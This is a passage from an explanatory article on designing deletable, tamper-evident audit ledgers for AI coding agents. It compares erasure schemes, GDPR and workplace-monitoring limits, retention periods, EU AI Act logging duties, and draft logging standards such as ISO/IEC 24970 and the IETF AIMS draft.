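Kodathala's aiAuthZ uses a simpler method. It encrypts messages, tool arguments and results under a master key, and its chain covers hashes of the content instead of the encrypted copies. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted columns, marks the rows as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain. Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure" and writes that the payloads become unrecoverable. But the master key is kept, so it could still decrypt the payloads in a database backup from the previous week. The content hashes also remain in the chain,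 and anyone who can read them can test guesses about the content. The software also records a reason for each decision, such as `path_denied:/etc/passwd`, so a person's name in a path would probably survive the redaction.

The Flight Recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues separates event records from payloads and gives each payload its own key. It calculates these keys with HKDF, a standard function for deriving one key from another:

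K_t = HKDF(master secret, ID of batch t)

k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, ID of event i)

This lets an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receive only the keys for those three, which can't be used to calculate any others. An auditor who obtains the batch key K_t, for example through a court order, can read every event in that batch.

Derived keys complicate deletion. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that deleting k_{t,i} is ineffective while K_t exists, because the software can calculate k_{t,i} again. They say the company has to destroy or "re-wrap" the batch's key material. Deleting K_t is likewise ineffective while the master secret exists, because anyone with that secret can recalculate K_t. Permanently destroying the batch key would also delete the whole batch of payloads, 100 in their tests, when the customer had asked to delete only one.

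The company can avoid this by generating a random key for each payload, encrypting it with a random monthly key, and storing the result. Deleting a stored payload key then erases one payload, and destroying the monthly key erases the whole month. Backups of both kinds of key still have to expire. The company can disclose individual payload keys, as in the Flight Recorder.

Another limit of the Flight Recorder is that its event records contain a hash of the unencrypted payload, and this hash remains after the key is gone. If the payload is predictable, a reader could still guess it and check the guess against the hash. Hashing the ciphertext instead, or adding a random value to the payload, would prevent this.

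Sharif's draft changes the chain itself by replacing a deleted record with a *tombstone*, which keeps the original ID, time and link to the previous record but not the content. The next record's link no longer matches, so the tombstone also stores the original record's hash, and checking software is supposed to accept the break. However, an attacker could hide event 6 behind a tombstone too, because computing the original hash requires no secret. The tombstone keeps the old signature, but that signature doesn't match the new content, so it can't show who authorised the deletion. The draft's checking procedure also requires verifiers to report any mismatch as tampering, with no exception for tombstones, so two programs that both follow the draft could disagree about the same ledger.

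### What remains after deletion

Destroying a key does not remove the fields outside the payload. In the Flight Recorder, these include the tool's name, the time and the identity of the recorder. A ledger with the location and approval fields needed for event 6 would also keep details such as file paths, branch names and Dana's account name. A path such as `/home/dana/` identifies her, and a branch called `fix-refund-for-j-meyer` identifies a customer. Teams should therefore prefer neutral names like `agent/issue-142`, or move names and paths that might identify someone into the payload.

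Deleting the test output from the ledger doesn't delete any copies in the model provider's stored calls, the telemetry server or the chat transcript on Dana's laptop, so the deletion process needs a list of these copies. Checkpoints outside the company are less of a problem because they contain only a length, a hash or root, and a signature.

Whether destroying a key legally counts as erasure is unsettled. The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that the answer for their design depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether anyone can link the remaining metadata to a person. They present key destruction as an operational measure and do not claim that it satisfies the law. Kodathala more confidently writes that erasure and an unbroken audit history "coexist", but offers no legal analysis. The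 cautious position is more convincing, especially where hashes of guessable content remain.

The right to erasure also has exceptions. A company may keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. If a customer is disputing an invoice that event 6 changed, the company may have good grounds to keep the related payloads, and destroying them could look like destroying evidence. The deletion software should therefore support holds on particular entries, and the ledger should record who places or lifts each hold.

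### Who may read the ledger

Most readers don't need the payloads. Dana's manager can see from the event records that the migration reached production after an approval for staging. An engineer repairing the invoices needs the script and the old data. The customer might receive only the keys to events 5 and 6. A sensible arrangement gives a fairly wide group access to the event records and releases each payload key on request, with a stated reason. The ledger should record these requests too, because a person who reads payloads without good cause is a risk to the company and its customers.

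Under the GDPR, Dana can ask for a copy of the personal data the company holds about her, which would include her approvals. The company has to be able to find these entries and withhold any parts that would reveal other people's data. Finding them is harder if the ledger uses pseudonyms, as Sharif's draft recommends for human operators, but the company can keep a separate, restricted table that links each pseudonym to a name. Destroying that table would protect Dana's privacy but make it difficult to prove who approved event 5.

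A ledger detailed enough to settle a dispute can also be used to monitor employees. It shows when an engineer starts work, how long she takes to answer a prompt and how often she refuses. Her manager could use this data to rank engineers. Under the GDPR, the company needs a legal basis for each purpose, and collecting records to investigate failures doesn't automatically allow it to use them for performance reviews. National employment law may add requirements. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say when a company introduces technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

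Engineers who know that the company counts their refusals may refuse less often, or agree on risky steps in conversations that no system records. The company should therefore state in writing what it uses the ledger for and who can search it by employee. It should also delete response times and similar details when investigators no longer need them.

### How long to keep each part

Event records are small and contain relatively little sensitive content, so a company can justify keeping them longer than payloads. The following schedule is an invented example for the "billing" company, not a legal recommendation.

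| Material | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and secret keys | Never stored | The name of the login is enough |
| Output of routine tests and file reads | 30 days | Engineers usually notice faults quickly |
| The model's reasoning text | 30 days | It provides leads but is weak evidence |
| Payloads of approvals and production changes | 12 months | A customer may notice a wrong invoice late |
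| Event records, including deletions | 3 years | They show what happened and what the company destroyed |
| Checkpoints and public keys | As long as the event records | Readers need them to check the chain |

Under this schedule, if a customer disputes an invoice after 14 months, the event records will show that a migration ran, who approved it and which database it reached, but nobody will be able to read the script's output. The company has to decide whether it can defend itself with only those records. A contract or a tax rule may require it to keep some records longer.

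Sharif's draft recommends keeping records for at least 12 months for systems that EU law classes as high-risk and six months for others. It sets no period for the separate store that holds raw inputs and outputs. That store needs its own deletion dates, or the data excluded from the ledger will accumulate there.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act contains explicit logging duties, but only for high-risk systems. Three articles are especially relevant:

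- *Article 12* says that high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime.
- *Article 19* requires providers, the organisations that develop such a system or put it on the market, to keep the logs under their control.
- *Article 26* places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system.

Both retention duties set a minimum of six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The period has to suit the system's purpose, so six months won't always be enough. According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, Article 12 names three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring by the provider after the sale, and monitoring by the deployer during operation. Article 12 prescribes no format or particular fields. The recording has to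 be automatic, so notes that an employee writes by hand after each run wouldn't satisfy it.

Deleting payloads early can conflict with the retention minimum. If the deployer of a high-risk system can identify a risk only from a payload's content, deleting that payload after 30 days could leave the remaining log inadequate. The team would have to move the information needed to identify the risk into the event record or keep the payload for at least six months.

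The text of Article 12 also doesn't require tamper-evidence or mention hash chains, signatures or any other cryptographic method. A Help Net Security article argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed. This goes too far, since a court or regulator may well believe an ordinary log that matches other records. The author, who is building a tool that signs agents' logs, also claims that any design with an outside signing key and a chain of receipts will satisfy what Article 12 is "getting at". But a perfectly signed log could still omit the events that the three purposes require. Tamper-evidence is still good practice for a company that expects disputes.

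Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 amended the Act and postponed the Article 12 duties. Zhao and colleagues report that these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. Many guides still give the old date of 2 August 2026, including the one by Help Net Security, which appeared before the amendment. Sharif's draft also gives the old date, although its latest version is from 19 August 2026.

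### Why an ordinary coding agent is not automatically high-risk

The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on what it does, and doesn't mention AI agents by name. Annex III lists uses such as scoring people's creditworthiness, filtering job applications, deciding on healthcare benefits and sorting emergency calls. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on machinery and medical devices, and covers AI that is a safety component of such a product or is the product itself. An agent that fixes issue 142 in an invoicing repository falls under neither annex, even though its mistakes can cost customers money.

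Help Net Security's claim that a developer's agent is "probably high-risk" is misleading for software development, though it may be true of an agent that decides on loans. Containing a general-purpose model doesn't make an agent high-risk either. Model providers have separate duties under another chapter of the Act.

The classification can change with the task. If Dana's company used the same agent to score its customers' creditworthiness, it would have built a system for an Annex III use and could take on the duties of a provider, even though another company supplied the model. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that don't materially influence decisions, but that exemption would be hard to claim for an agent that acts on its own results.

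If the agent only wrote the code for a system that filters job applications, the filter would be the high-risk system, and Article 12 would require logs of the filter's operation. The coding agent's ledger could help the company explain how it built the filter, but it wouldn't replace those logs.

Annex III also includes AI systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A company whose coding agent isn't high-risk could still create a high-risk system by using AI to rate its engineers from the approvals in the ledger.

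A coding agent that the AI Act does not class as high-risk processes personal data and confidential material, so the GDPR, employment law and the company's contracts still apply.

### Standards and drafts in September 2026

Since Article 12 doesn't specify a method, companies may look to technical standards. The table below compares the Act with four standards and drafts, which differ greatly in authority.

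| Document | Kind | Status in late September 2026 | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Law | In force, with these duties applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | International standard in preparation | Final draft | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
| prEN 18229-1 | European standard in preparation | Under approval | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
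| AIMS | Draft of an IETF working group | First working-group version, September 2026 | Nobody by law; its requirements apply to products that claim to implement it |
| *Agent Audit Trail* | One person's proposal to the IETF | Second version, expires 19 February 2027 | Nobody by law; its requirements apply to products that claim to implement it |

ISO/IEC 24970 describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*. It's meant for use with a risk management system. An earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), was open for voting from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. Zhao and colleagues report that the project has been at stage 50.20 since 28 August 2026. This is ISO's final ballot stage, which normally lasts eight weeks, so the result should follow in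 late October. A vendor that already advertises compliance with ISO/IEC 24970 can only mean a draft, and the 2025 draft carries a warning that nobody may refer to it as an International Standard before publication.

The European document, *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 1: Logging*, contains terminology, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the May 2026 draft sent to national standards bodies for comment. The Serbian standards institute's page, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists the comment period as 28 May to 27 July. Zhao and colleagues found the document listed as "Under Approval" on 29 September.

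Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains how the two fit together. ISO develops the technical content, and the European standards bodies connect it to the Act through an annex that maps clauses to legal requirements. Such a standard can create a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The presumption applies only after the European Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. Before then, following either draft is reasonable preparation but gives no such legal protection. Even after publication, the standard remains voluntary, and a company can show compliance in another way.

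AIMS (AI Identity Management System) is the working-group successor to the *AI-Auth* draft on agents' permissions. It is unrelated to the AI management systems in ISO/IEC 42001, which share the abbreviation. The AIMS draft states that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident", which Article 12 does not explicitly require. But a "MUST" in an Internet-Draft is a requirement for implementing the draft, not a legal duty, and the working group can still change it.

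AIMS also sets seven minimum fields for an audit record. An individual draft on authorization evidence, submitted to the IETF, lists the seven as they stood before the working group adopted AIMS. The table applies them to event 6.

| Minimum field | Possible entry for event 6 |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | The "billing" agent's ID |
| Delegated subject | Dana |
| Resource or tool | `migrate` |
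| Action requested and authorization decision | Run migration, allowed |
| Timestamp and correlation identifier | 10:05:13 UTC, run r-142-1 |
| Attestation or risk state | No attestation |
| Remediation or revocation events | None |

This record fills every field but doesn't show which database the migration reached. Zhao and colleagues criticise the same gap, noting that the minimum includes the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect. An implementer can also satisfy "resource or tool" by naming the migration program and leaving out the database. A team that adopts AIMS should add the exact arguments and the resolved target. The earlier version also left the format of the record open, so the individual draft proposes one based on SCITT, the IETF's design for transparency services.

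Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* covers formats in much more detail than AIMS but has less standing. It is an individual draft, which anyone can submit, and the "Standards Track" label on its first page shows only the status Sharif intends for it. Its legal summary is also unreliable. Besides using the old date, it places the six-month minimum in Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26. It says that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards, but the provision lists the three purposes. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes, although that standard covers logging. A team can still borrow the draft's useful ideas, such as separate records before and after an action, but it shouldn't rely on the draft's compliance checklist instead of reading the Act.
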